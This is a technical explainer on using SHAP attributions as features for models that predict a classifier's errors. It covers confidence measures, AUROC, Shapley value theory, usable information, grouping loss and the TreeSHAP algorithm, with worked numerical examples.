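# SHAP attributions as features for predicting a model's errors

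## Error predictors and Shapley attributions

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. A bank's classifier, for example, might sort loan applicants into those likely to repay and those likely to default. Classifiers make mistakes, and their users would like to know which predictions to check by hand. One way to find out is to train a second model, called an *error predictor*, to estimate the chance that the first model, called the *base classifier*, is wrong about a given input.

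Some researchers use SHAP attributions as features for an error predictor. These are signed numbers, one per input feature, that divide up the base classifier's score for a single prediction. SHAP began as a way to explain predictions to people, and feeding its output to another model is a later use. How much the attributions help depends on how well the base classifier's errors can be predicted from its ordinary output, which requires no extra computation.

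### Confidence scores from the classifier's own output

Most classifiers compute a raw score for each class before they compute any probability. XGBoost, a widely used library for models that add up many decision trees, grows separate trees for each class when there are more than two, according to XGBoost's *Prediction*, a page of the library's manual. A raw score can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

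$$p_c = \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

where $s_c$ is the raw score of class $c$. If three classes have raw scores of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, and the probabilities come out at 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier predicts the first class. With two classes a single raw score $s$ is enough. It is the log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, and $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ turns it back into a probability.

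The simplest estimate of confidence is the highest probability, 0.67 in the example. The probability gap is the highest probability minus the second-highest, 0.42 in the example. Entropy, $-\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$, measures how evenly the probability is spread over the classes, so a high value means low confidence. It is 0 when one class has all the probability, 1.10 when three classes have equal shares, and 0.83 in the example.

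With two classes, these measures always rank predictions in the same order because $p$ determines all of them, but with more classes they can disagree. For example, one prediction might have probabilities 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and another 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. The highest probability is the same in both. The first prediction is much less certain by the gap between the top two probabilities (0.01 against 0.25), but the second is less certain by entropy (0.74 against 1.04).

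The probabilities are poor estimates of how likely a prediction is to be correct. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and found that its wrong predictions had an average highest probability of 80%. A network for handwritten digits gave random noise a probability of 91%. Ranking predictions by their highest probability was far more useful. A randomly chosen correct CIFAR-10 prediction had a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one 93% of the time, and for a classifier of film reviews the figure was 82%. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, still treat the highest probability as the standard to beat, and report that no other measure computed from the raw scores alone beats it consistently.

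Calibration rescales a model's probabilities to match observed frequencies, but it does little to improve how predictions rank by confidence. Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2021) point out in *Detecting and Mitigating Test-time Failure Risks via Model-agnostic Uncertainty Learning* that this rescaling leaves the ranking unchanged, so a confident error still ranks above an unsure correct prediction. Temperature scaling, a popular method, can reorder predictions when there are several classes, but Chen, Navrátil and colleagues (2018) found in *Confidence Scoring Using Whitebox Meta-models with Linear Classifier Probes* that it made essentially no difference to error detection.

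### The error predictor and how to score it

To build an error predictor, one runs the base classifier $b$ on examples whose true class $y$ is known and gives each example a new label:

$$z = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } b(x) \neq y \\ 0 & \text{if } b(x) = y \end{cases}$$

A second model then learns to predict $z$ and outputs an estimated chance of error. Its inputs can include the original features, the class probabilities and the attributions. *MetaErr* (Totakura and Chakraborty, 2026) used only the original input. Its error predictor for CIFAR-10 received the same photographs as the base classifier, a deliberately weak network with 64% accuracy. On the 70% of predictions with the lowest estimated chance of error, accuracy rose to 91.5%. Selecting the same share by the base classifier's highest class probability, without a second model, gave 90.9%.

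Papers differ on whether a label of 1 means a correct prediction or an error. Totakura and Chakraborty use 1 for a correct prediction, and Chen and colleagues likewise have their second model estimate the probability that the prediction is correct. Tran, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence for Robust Network Intrusion Detection*, use 1 for an error, as above, but describe the output as the probability that the prediction is correct. Under their own label, it is the probability of an error. Anyone reusing code or numbers from this literature should check the label, because a good error predictor can look terrible if its score is reversed.

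Plain accuracy is a bad yardstick for such a model. If the base classifier is right 95% of the time, an error predictor that never flags anything is 95% accurate. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen error gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct prediction. Suppose two errors score 0.8 and 0.3 and three correct predictions score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. That makes six pairs of an error with a correct prediction. The error at 0.8 wins all three of its pairs, and the error at 0.3 wins two and loses to the 0.6. The AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking gives 1. (The 93% for CIFAR-10 above is an AUROC.)

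AUROC averages over every threshold, including ones that would give a reviewer a very large number of false alarms. TP@TN=.95 uses a single strict threshold and measures the share of errors caught when 5% of correct predictions are wrongly flagged. For example, in a test set with 100 correct predictions and 20 errors, the threshold is set so that exactly 5 of the correct predictions score above it. If 9 of the errors also score above it, TP@TN=.95 is 9/20, or 0.45.

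Neither measure accounts for how rare errors are, and this matters a lot in practice. Applied to 10,000 predictions of which 200 are wrong, the same error predictor catches 90 errors and raises 490 false alarms (5% of the 9,800 correct predictions), so fewer than one flag in six marks a real error. Hendrycks and Gimpel saw the same effect on CIFAR-10, where about 5% of predictions were wrong. Their AUROC was 93%, but the area under the precision-recall curve for errors, which does depend on how many of the flags are real, was only 43%.

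*X-MAP* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses SHAP patterns to flag misclassified spam and phishing messages. It reports a similar-sounding figure, the false-rejection rate at a 95% true-rejection rate, but this holds the opposite quantity fixed. The threshold is set to catch 95% of errors, and the figure is the share of correct predictions rejected at that threshold, so lower is better.

### Dividing a score among the features

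SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players according to what each contributed. This is difficult when a player's contribution depends on which other players are present. Lloyd Shapley's 1953 solution adds the players one at a time, credits each with the resulting change in the payoff, and averages that credit over every possible order. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, apply this to a model by treating the input features as the players and the model's output for one input as the payoff.

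A payoff for an incomplete team then needs a meaning, since most models cannot run with half their inputs missing. The *value function* $v(S)$ supplies it: a rule for what the model outputs when only the features in the set $S$ are known. Lundberg and Lee define it as a conditional expectation,

$$v(S) = E[f(z) \mid z_S = x_S],$$

the average output over inputs $z$ that share the values of $x$ on the features in $S$. In practice the average runs over some reference rows, the *background data*. With no features known, $v(\varnothing)$ is just the average output, which is the *base value*.

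A toy credit model with two yes-or-no features illustrates the procedure. Its raw score is the log-odds of default, and the background data contain one applicant for each combination of feature values.

| | Low debt | High debt |
|---|---|---|
| No late payments | −3 | −2 |
| Late payments | −1 | 2 |

The applicant with late payments and high debt has a raw score of 2. The base value, which is the average of the four cells, is −1. The average score is 0.5 when only the late payments are known (the bottom row) and 0 when only the debt is known (the right-hand column). If late payments come first, they raise the score from −1 to 0.5 and contribute 1.5, and debt then raises it from 0.5 to 2 and also contributes 1.5. If debt comes first, it contributes 1 and late payments contribute 2. Averaging the two orders gives late payments 1.75 and debt 1.25.

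With more features there are more orders, and it is easier to group them by which features have already arrived. For a set $F$ of features, the attribution of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is the change that feature $i$ makes when it joins the features in $S$. The fraction is the share of all $|F|!$ feature orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. There are $|S|!$ ways to arrange the features before $i$ and $(|F|-|S|-1)!$ ways to arrange those after it. In the toy model, both possible sets get a weight of one half.

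The property that matters most for what follows is additivity, which Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. The base value plus the attributions equals the model's output exactly:

$$f(x) = v(\varnothing) + \sum_{i \in F} \phi_i.$$

For the applicant, the base value plus the attributions equals the raw score, −1 + 1.75 + 1.25 = 2. The sum holds because the steps lead from the base value to the full score in any order, so their averages over all orders do too. It holds on the scale being explained, which here is the raw score, so the attributions do not add up to the probability of default, 0.88.

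Lundberg and Lee also proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions that satisfy local accuracy and two other conditions. Missingness requires that a feature absent from the input get an attribution of zero. Consistency requires that a feature's attribution not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are. The attributions are unique only for a given value function, though people often cite this uniqueness as a reason to trust SHAP. Many implementations fill in the unknown features from background data without regard to the known ones, as if all features were independent. This changes nothing in the toy model, where the features are independent. When features correlate, taking the known features into account can produce different attributions for the same prediction, and both sets satisfy local accuracy.

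The formula is also slow to compute directly, since thirty features have more than a billion subsets. For tree models, *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) gives a method that computes exact values in polynomial time. When a classifier has more than two classes, each class has its own raw score and so its own attributions. XGBoost returns one row per class, with an extra column for the base value, so a model with 12 features and 15 classes yields 15 rows of 13 numbers for every prediction. Tran and colleagues keep only the row for the class that the base classifier chose, the *predicted-class attributions*, and append it to the original features as input for the error predictor.

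### The question for the attributions

A classifier's uncertainty can be *aleatoric*, meaning it comes from chance in the outcome itself, or *epistemic*, meaning it comes from ignorance. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) illustrate aleatoric uncertainty with a coin toss and epistemic uncertainty with the question of whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means head or tail, which a dictionary would settle. More data does not always remove epistemic uncertainty, contrary to the usual description. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) gives a case in which no amount of further data of the same kind helps, but a single observation of another kind does.

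Predicted probabilities tend to reflect aleatoric uncertainty, which is greatest near the boundary between classes, and can miss epistemic uncertainty. In an example from Lahoti and colleagues, a network misclassifies a garment photograph with a confidence of 0.94. Photographs of that kind barely occur in the training data. An error predictor is useful in cases like this if its features contain some sign of the problem.

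SHAP attributions are easy to overrate as features because an error predictor may do well simply by using them to rebuild the model's confidence score, which was already available. In a two-class model, adding the attributions to the base value and applying $1/(1+e^{-s})$ to the sum $s$ gives the probability $p$. Shin and Kim's experiments with neural image classifiers suggest how large this effect can be, although they used features other than SHAP. They measured how far an image's internal features lay from those of training images. Comparing only with training images of the predicted class, rather than with all of them, raised AUROC by 5.6 percentage points when they used the distance alone. The gain fell to about 0.2 points when they combined the distance with the highest probability, which already contained most of the information the comparison had picked up.

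Training a second model can improve error prediction even when its only inputs are the classifier's probabilities. In Chen and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, the highest probability, an error predictor trained on the class probabilities, and one trained on signals from inside the network all reached an AUROC of 0.91. After the researchers gave 30% of the training images wrong labels, the figures were 0.74, 0.80 and 0.88, respectively. The internal signals helped there, but nearly half of the gain over the highest probability came from training a second model on the probabilities alone. An error predictor that uses SHAP should therefore be compared with that second model, rather than with the highest probability, to test whether the attributions help find mistakes when the classifier's probabilities are already available.

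## What attributions can tell an error predictor

In principle, attributions add nothing for an error predictor that already receives the input. For a given base classifier and background data, a fixed calculation turns each input into its attributions, and running it twice on the same row gives the same numbers. If $\phi(x)$ stands for the attributions of input $x$ and $z$ for the error label, then

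$$P(z = 1 \mid x, \phi(x)) = P(z = 1 \mid x).$$

The data processing inequality in information theory is a general version of this. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and nothing calculated from $X$ alone can have more mutual information with $Z$ than $X$ has. Approximate attributions that rely on random sampling vary between runs, but this variation is noise and contains no information about errors.

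The argument is correct, but it applies equally to the base classifier's probabilities, which are also a fixed function of the input and yet are the best single guide to its mistakes. It assumes an ideal error predictor, whereas real ones are small models with few examples of errors to learn from. An ideal predictor would make the base classifier redundant. With two classes, for example, a chance of error above 50% means that the other class is more likely, so one could switch the prediction. *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?* (Ye and Durrett, 2021) makes the same point about its two-class language tasks, where predicting whether the model is right amounts to solving the original task.

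The argument also holds only if the error predictor receives the whole input. An auditor who has a bank's scores but not its customer records does get new information from the attributions.

### Information that a small model can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, measure information relative to the models that are allowed to use it. One chooses a family of models $\mathcal{V}$, such as all logistic regressions, and finds the lowest average log loss that any of them can reach when predicting $Z$ from $X$. The usable information is the improvement over the best prediction made without $X$:

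$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Z) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \mid X).$$

If the family contains every possible function, usable information is ordinary mutual information. For smaller families, the data processing inequality no longer holds. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which in theory contains exactly as much information as the decrypted text, although a language model can use only the decrypted text. *Data Checklist* (2024) states that a transformed feature creates no information and can only make existing information more usable.

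Attributions can help a simple error predictor use an interaction between features that it could not learn from the features themselves. Suppose a base classifier has two independent features, each equally often +1 or −1, and a raw score for class 1 of $2x_1x_2$. The base value is 0, and the average score stays at 0 when only one feature is known, so the two features split the final score equally. Both attributions are +1 when the signs agree and −1 when they differ. Suppose also that the classifier is always right when the signs agree and wrong 30% of the time when they differ. A logistic regression on $x_1$ and $x_2$ cannot find this pattern, because the error rate is 15% for either value of either feature. Using one of the attributions as its input instead lowers its average log loss from 0.42 to 0.31, the lowest any model can reach. The classifier's highest class probability doesn't help,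 because it is always 0.88, but the predicted class would work as well as the attributions.

In more realistic cases, the attributions contain what the base classifier learned from its training labels. In the credit model of the previous section, late payments had an attribution of 1.75 for an applicant with high debt and 1.25 for one with low debt. An error predictor with only the raw features would have to learn this interaction from its own few labels. A base classifier that is 95% accurate makes only 500 errors in 10,000 new examples. Ye and Durrett trained error predictors on 500 or fewer examples, which included both correct and incorrect predictions, mostly on data unlike the base model's training set.

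Xu and colleagues also prove a bound on the gap between the true usable information and an estimate of it from $n$ examples. The bound is looser for more complex families of models, and for typical families it shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. This favours a simple model with well-prepared features when errors are scarce. If that is why attributions help, the benefit should be largest for small error predictors with few labels and fade as the model or the data grow.

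Attributions also discard information, which is a reason to use them alongside the original features rather than instead of them. A feature that the base classifier ignores gets an attribution of 0, even if it would help predict the errors. Tree models compare features with thresholds, so, all else equal, an income of ten million and an income just above the highest threshold get the same attribution.

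### Are errors easier to separate?

A bolder hypothesis is that attributions rearrange the data so that errors are easier to separate from correct predictions. In *On the Suitability of SHAP Explanations for Refining Classifications*, Arslan, Lebichot and colleagues describe SHAP as a nonlinear transformation into a more separable space, much as a support vector machine maps data into a space where a flat surface can divide the classes. They reasoned that since human analysts can use SHAP to spot false alarms, an algorithm might too.

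Additivity guarantees one kind of separation. A two-class classifier with the usual threshold of 0.5 predicts class 1 when the raw score is above 0, which happens when

$$\sum_i \phi_i > -v(\varnothing).$$

The classifier's decision boundary is flat in the space of attributions, however tangled the classes are in the original features. But it separates the classes that the classifier predicts, so false alarms and true alarms, which are both predictions of class 1, lie on the same side. Any separation between them has to come from something else, most obviously their distance from the boundary, which is the classifier's confidence.

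The evidence so far does not rule out that attributions make errors easier to separate from correct predictions. Arslan and colleagues clustered true and false alarms and scored how well the clusters matched the two groups, from 0 to 1. With attributions in place of the original features, the score rose from 0.006 to 0.086 on census data but fell from 0.132 to 0.077 on a bank's fraud data, and all four scores are low. A follow-up, *Towards Refined Classifications Driven by SHAP Explanations* (Arslan, Lebichot and colleagues, 2022), reports that a neural network did better with attributions than with the original features, and suggests this is because attributions separate the groups better. However, the attributions came from a separate boosted-tree classifier, so the network could match that classifier by adding up its inputs. A fairer test would compare attributions with the original features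 plus the boosted trees' raw score. If attributions still did better, that would support the hypothesis.

### Equal confidence, different evidence

The attributions can only improve on the confidence score if they distinguish between predictions with the same score. They certainly can differ there. In a two-class model with a base value of 0, these two predictions have the same raw score and the same probability:

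| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Raw score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction A | +0.5 | +0.3 | +0.2 | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| Prediction B | +3.0 | −2.5 | +0.5 | 1.0 | 0.73 |

Prediction A rests on three weak pieces of evidence that agree, and prediction B on two strong pieces that conflict. Denœux (2018), in *Logistic Regression, Neural Networks and Dempster-Shafer Theory*, gives a way to measure the difference. Dempster-Shafer theory is a theory of belief in which some belief can stay unassigned when evidence is lacking. Denœux adds up the positive contributions to the score, $w^+$, and the sizes of the negative ones, $w^-$. The probability depends only on $w^+ - w^-$, but the degree of conflict depends on both:

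$$\kappa = \left[1 - e^{-w^+}\right]\left[1 - e^{-w^-}\right].$$

Prediction A has $w^+ = 1$ and $w^- = 0$, so its conflict is 0. Prediction B has $w^+ = 3.5$ and $w^- = 2.5$, so its conflict is 0.89. The unassigned belief is higher for A (0.37) than for B (0.02). For a linear classifier whose attributions treat the features as independent, each of Denœux's contributions is the feature's SHAP attribution plus an equal share of the base value. For trees, using attributions in the formula is only an analogy. The theory also treats the contributions as independent pieces of evidence, but correlated features don't provide independent evidence.

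Denœux illustrates the distinction with data on heart attacks among South African men, using only age and cholesterol as features. The model gives a probability near 0.5 both to a young man with high cholesterol, whose two features conflict, and to a man near the cut-off on both, whose features give little evidence either way. *Multifaceted Uncertainty Estimation for Label-Efficient Deep Learning* extends the idea to many classes by splitting entropy into a part due to missing evidence and a part due to strong but conflicting evidence.

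The conflict among B's attributions does not imply that prediction B is much more likely to be wrong. Suppose each attribution is off by a random 10% or so. The raw score of B then has a standard deviation of about 0.39, against 0.06 for A, so B's probability is much less certain. But the deviations go both ways and nearly cancel, so on average the chance that B is correct falls only from 0.731 to about 0.724. Conflict predicts errors only if the classifier is wrong in a systematic way, for example if it gives too much weight to a high income whenever late payments push the score the other way. Fresh labels can reveal such a bias, and the attributions can help a small model locate it.

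Calibration does not rule out a bias of this kind. A calibrated classifier is right in 73% of the cases to which it gives a probability of 0.73, but it could be right in 80% of those like A and 66% of those like B, if the two are equally common. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) study the resulting loss, the *grouping loss*, in *Beyond calibration*. Under squared error, it is the average variance of the true probability among cases with the same score. Recalibration cannot remove it, because cases with the same score all get the same new score.

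To estimate the grouping loss, Perez-Lebel and colleagues sorted predictions into bands of similar confidence. Within each band, they used half of the data to split the cases into regions and the other half to measure how often the model was right in each region. Image classifiers trained on ordinary photographs had substantial grouping loss on paintings, toys and tattoos of the same objects, but little or none on ordinary photographs. A language model that classified questions by topic had grouping loss on topics absent from its fine-tuning data, but the researchers found no evidence of it on topics included in that data.

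These regions came from the networks' internal activations, not from SHAP, but the results suggest when attributions could help. Attributions may add little when new data resemble the training data and much more after the data shift, but then the error predictor needs labelled examples of the shifted data to learn which patterns go with errors.

The same procedure works with attributions in place of activations. If cases like A and B had error rates of 20% and 34%, about 150 of each would be enough to detect the difference 80% of the time. The probability bands have to be narrow, because in a band from 0.5 to 1, attributions could appear to separate errors from correct predictions when they only separate low probabilities from high ones. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that wide bands inflate the grouping loss in this way, and they subtract an estimate of the inflation.

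### Which class to explain

The discussion so far has assumed one set of attributions per prediction. A two-class model essentially has only one, because the log-odds of the other class is $-s$, so switching classes flips the sign of the base value and of every attribution.

Which class the attributions explain matters for a simple error predictor. If they always explain class 1, the classifier is confident when their sum is very high or very low and unsure in between. A logistic regression cannot use this pattern, because its output can only rise or only fall with the sum. Attributions for the predicted class avoid this problem, since a higher sum then generally means more confidence.

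Predicted-class attributions don't show which class the classifier chose. In the earlier example with $2x_1x_2$, they are +1 and +1 in every case, so the difference between the groups disappears. The base value also depends on the predicted class. If it is −1 for default, it is +1 for repayment, so attributions that sum to 3 give a probability of 0.88 for a predicted default and 0.98 for a predicted repayment. Adding the predicted class as a feature solves both problems.

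More is lost when there are three or more classes. Predicted-class attributions and their base value recover the raw score of the predicted class, but nothing about the runner-up. The first class wins with a raw score of 2 in each of these cases, and its attributions could be identical in all three:

| Raw scores | Probabilities | Probability gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1.9, −3 | 0.52, 0.47, 0.00 | 0.05 |
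| 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.42 |
| 2, −1, −1 | 0.91, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.86 |

Even the predicted class's raw score means little by itself, because raw scores of 5, 4 and 3 give the same probabilities as 2, 1 and 0. Denœux notes the same ambiguity in the weights of multiclass models and resolves it by subtracting the average over the classes. Another option is to subtract the runner-up's attributions from those of the predicted class. These differences and the difference in base values add up to the difference between the two raw scores, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the two classes' probabilities. The subtraction removes any contribution that a feature makes equally to both classes.

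*Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) avoids the difficulty by sorting network traffic only into malicious and benign, partly because two classes give cleaner feature contributions. When a task has many classes, an error predictor can use the attributions for all of them, but this multiplies the number of features by the number of classes. The 12 features and 15 classes in the previous section's example give 180 attributions per prediction, which is a lot of inputs for a predictor trained on a few hundred errors.

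Adding the class probabilities takes much less computation than adding attributions for every class, and it directly restores the runner-up's score and its gap from the top class. In the intrusion-detection experiments of Tran and colleagues, the SHAP error predictor received no probabilities, while another version received the sorted probabilities and the gap but no attributions, so comparing the two cannot show what attributions add to probabilities. Attributions for all classes should also be compared with predicted-class attributions, both with and without the sorted probabilities as inputs. If the all-class attributions lose their advantage once the probabilities are added, the missing runner-up score explains the gain. If they keep it, the error predictor is also using which features support the runner-up.

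## Computing exact attributions for tree models

An error predictor needs attributions for every training example and every prediction it evaluates, often tens of thousands in all. Computing them directly from the Shapley formula is infeasible for most models. The formula requires the model's average output $v(S)$ for every subset $S$ of known features, and $M$ features have $2^M$ subsets. Skipping subsets can give wrong attributions, because a feature may matter only in combination with one particular set of others. Lundberg and colleagues point out that the problem is NP-hard for arbitrary models, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. One can either estimate the attributions from a sample of subsets, which works for any model, or exploit the model's structure.

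### Estimating attributions from a sample of subsets

Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in the same 2017 paper as SHAP itself, treats the attributions as the coefficients of a linear regression. Each subset $S$ is a data point, the outcome is $v(S)$, and the inputs record which features $S$ contains. The coefficients minimise

$$\sum_{S} \pi(S)\Bigl[v(S) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i\Bigr]^2, \qquad \pi(S) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|S|}\,|S|\,(M-|S|)},$$

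where the sum leaves out the empty and the full set, and the coefficients must add up to $f(x) - v(\varnothing)$. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights the regression over all subsets returns exactly the Shapley values. The weights favour very small and very large subsets. With ten features, a subset of one feature has 70 times the weight of a subset of five.

In practice, Kernel SHAP fits the regression to a sample of subsets, so the result depends on which subsets it draws. The error shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ subsets, so halving it takes about four times as many. For each subset, the model runs once per background row, with that row's values in place of the unknown features. With 2,000 subsets and 100 background rows, explaining one prediction takes 200,000 model runs.

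Lundberg and colleagues measured the computation needed for a model with 333 features that predicts kidney failure. They increased the sample until the standard deviation between repeated runs fell below 1% of the tenth-largest attribution. At that precision, their experiments on this dataset alone would have taken almost two days of processor time, even with a single background row to reduce the computation.

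Sampling error is especially harmful to an error predictor. The regression forces the attributions to add up to the right total, so sampling error affects only how that total is divided among the features. That division is the only part of the attributions that can give the predictor information beyond the model's raw score.

### TreeSHAP, leaf by leaf

For tree models no sampling is necessary. Consider a single tree with two yes-or-no features and 100 training rows:

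| | $x_2 = 0$ | $x_2 = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1 = 0$ | value 0, 10 rows | value 0, 50 rows |
| $x_1 = 1$ | value 2, 30 rows | value 10, 10 rows |

The tree splits on $x_1$ first, and on $x_2$ only where $x_1 = 1$, so it has three leaves. The 60 rows with $x_1 = 0$ share one of them. For the input (1, 1) the output is 10. The base value is the average output over the 100 rows, 1.6, so the two attributions must add up to 8.4.

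*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) computes $v(S)$ by sending the input down the tree. At a split on a known feature, the input follows the branch that matches its value. At a split on an unknown feature, it takes both branches, and the results are averaged in proportion to the number of training rows in each. This rule is called the *path-dependent* value function. When only $x_1$ is known, the result is the average of 2 and 10 over the 40 rows with $x_1 = 1$, which is 4. When only $x_2$ is known, the left branch gives 0 with a weight of 0.6 and the right branch gives 10 with a weight of 0.4, so the result is also 4. Each feature therefore adds 2.4 if it comes first and 6 if it comes second, and its attribution is the average, 4.2.

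Doing this separately for every subset would still take exponential time. TreeSHAP reaches the same answer in one pass by working out what each leaf contributes. Only the features on the path to a leaf affect its contribution, and two numbers describe each of them. Let $r_j$ be the share of training rows that stay on the path at the splits on feature $j$. Let $h_j$ be 1 if the input itself stays on the path at those splits, and 0 if it doesn't. When the features in $S$ are known, the leaf's value counts towards the average output with the weight

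$$\prod_{j \in S} h_j \prod_{j \notin S} r_j,$$

where both products cover only features on the path. For the leaf with value 10, $r$ is 0.4 for $x_1$ and 0.25 for $x_2$, and $h$ is 1 for both.

A path with $D$ features still has $2^D$ such products. But a subset's Shapley weight depends only on its size, so TreeSHAP keeps one running total for each size, or $D + 1$ totals in all. The total $w_k$ is the sum of the products for all subsets of $k$ known features, multiplied by the Shapley weight for that size.

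The totals change each time the algorithm moves down to a split on a new feature, in a step that Lundberg and colleagues call EXTEND. A subset of size $k$ on the longer path either leaves out the new feature, so it already had size $k$, or includes it, so it had size $k-1$ before. When the $n$-th feature joins the path, with numbers $r$ and $h$, the totals become

$$w_k^{\text{new}} = r\,\frac{n-k}{n+1}\,w_k + h\,\frac{k}{n+1}\,w_{k-1}.$$

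The fractions update the Shapley weights for the longer path. The EXTEND step in the pseudocode published by Lundberg and colleagues divides by the old path length, which sets the total for the empty subset to zero if implemented literally. The divisor must be the new length, as in the formula here.

On the path to the leaf with value 10, the totals start at 1. Adding $x_1$ gives totals of 0.2 for zero known features and 0.5 for one. Adding $x_2$ gives 0.033, 0.108 and 0.333 for zero, one and two known features.

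At the leaf, the algorithm has to credit each feature on the path. The Shapley formula compares subsets of the *other* features with and without the feature in question, so that feature must first come out of the totals. This step, UNWIND, solves the EXTEND formula backwards, starting from the largest size. Removing $x_1$ from the three totals gives $\tfrac{3}{2} \times 0.333 = 0.5$ for one known feature and then $3 \times (0.108 - 0.4 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.5) = 0.125$ for none. These are the totals for a path that contains only $x_2$. The leaf then adds

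$$\text{leaf value} \times (h_i - r_i) \times \sum_k w_k$$

to the attribution of feature $i$. The bracket is the change in the leaf's weight when feature $i$ becomes known. For $x_1$ this is $10 \times 0.6 \times 0.625 = 3.75$. The three leaves together give the attributions found above:

| Leaf | Value | Added to $x_1$ | Added to $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 = 0$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$ | 2 | 0.45 | −1.05 |
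| $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 1$ | 10 | 3.75 | 5.25 |
| Total | | 4.2 | 4.2 |

UNWIND can remove any feature from the path because the order in which features are added doesn't affect the totals. TreeSHAP also relies on this when a path splits on the same feature twice, for example on income above 20,000 and later on income above 50,000. It removes the earlier entry and adds the feature again with the combined share of rows.

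EXTEND and UNWIND each go through at most $D$ totals, where $D$ is now the depth of the tree. An internal node needs a constant number of these calls, but a leaf needs one UNWIND for each feature on its path, so it takes up to $D^2$ operations. With $L$ leaves per tree and $T$ trees, the running time is on the order of $TLD^2$. The trees can be handled one at a time because the Shapley values of a sum of models are the sums of the individual models' Shapley values.

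For a model with $T = 1,000$ trees of depth 10, up to $L = 1,024$ leaves per tree, and $M = 100$ features, the direct method takes on the order of $TL2^M$ operations, about $10^{36}$, while TreeSHAP takes about $10^8$. Lundberg and colleagues explained a prediction of an XGBoost model of this size in 0.08 seconds. They checked that TreeSHAP is correct by comparing it with the direct calculation on thousands of random models with fewer than 15 features.

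Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* that, for a fixed tree, every attribution is a weighted sum of the leaf values. The weights depend on the input, the tree's splits and the value function, but not on the leaf values. In the table of leaves, the attribution of $x_1$ is 0.225 times the value of the second leaf plus 0.375 times the value of the third. A leaf value estimated from only a few training rows can therefore make the attributions imprecise.

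### Path-dependent and interventional values

The same tree can give different attributions if the unknown features take their values from background rows. The *interventional* value function keeps the input's values for the known features and replaces all the others with those of a background row $x'$:

$$v(S) = E_{x'}\bigl[f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})\bigr],$$

where $\bar S$ stands for the features outside $S$ and the average runs over the background rows.

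Lundberg and colleagues give a separate algorithm for this, Independent Tree SHAP, which compares the input with one background row at a time. Where both rows go the same way at a split, the algorithm follows that branch. Where they part, it follows both and records which row supplied the feature. Suppose it reaches a leaf after $V$ features on which the rows parted, $U$ of them with the input's value. The leaf's value then counts with a weight of $(U-1)!\,(V-U)!/V!$ for each feature taken from the input, and $-U!\,(V-U-1)!/V!$ for each taken from the background row. For the input (1, 1) in the example, the four kinds of background row give:

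| Background row | Number of rows | Credit to $x_1$ | Credit to $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| (0, 1) | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 30 | 0 | 8 |
| (1, 1) | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 100 | 5.6 | 2.8 |

The interventional attributions are 5.6 for $x_1$ and 2.8 for $x_2$, which add up to 8.4. The path-dependent attributions, 4.2 each, have the same sum. The rules give different values when only $x_1$ is known. The path-dependent rule uses the 40 training rows with $x_1 = 1$, a quarter of which have $x_2 = 1$, and gives 4. The interventional rule uses all 100 rows, 60 of which have $x_2 = 1$, and gives 6.8, so it attributes more of the score to $x_1$. If only 15 of the 60 rows with $x_1 = 0$ had $x_2 = 1$, the features would be independent and both rules would attribute 4.2 to each.

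*Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) calls the path-dependent algorithm "Conditional TreeSHAP", but the algorithm only approximates the conditional expectation that Lundberg and Lee used to define SHAP. In the example, the true average output among rows with $x_2 = 1$ is 1.67, because 50 of those 60 rows have $x_1 = 0$. The path-dependent rule gives 4 because the tree never splits on $x_2$ where $x_1 = 0$, so it has no record of how $x_2$ is distributed there.

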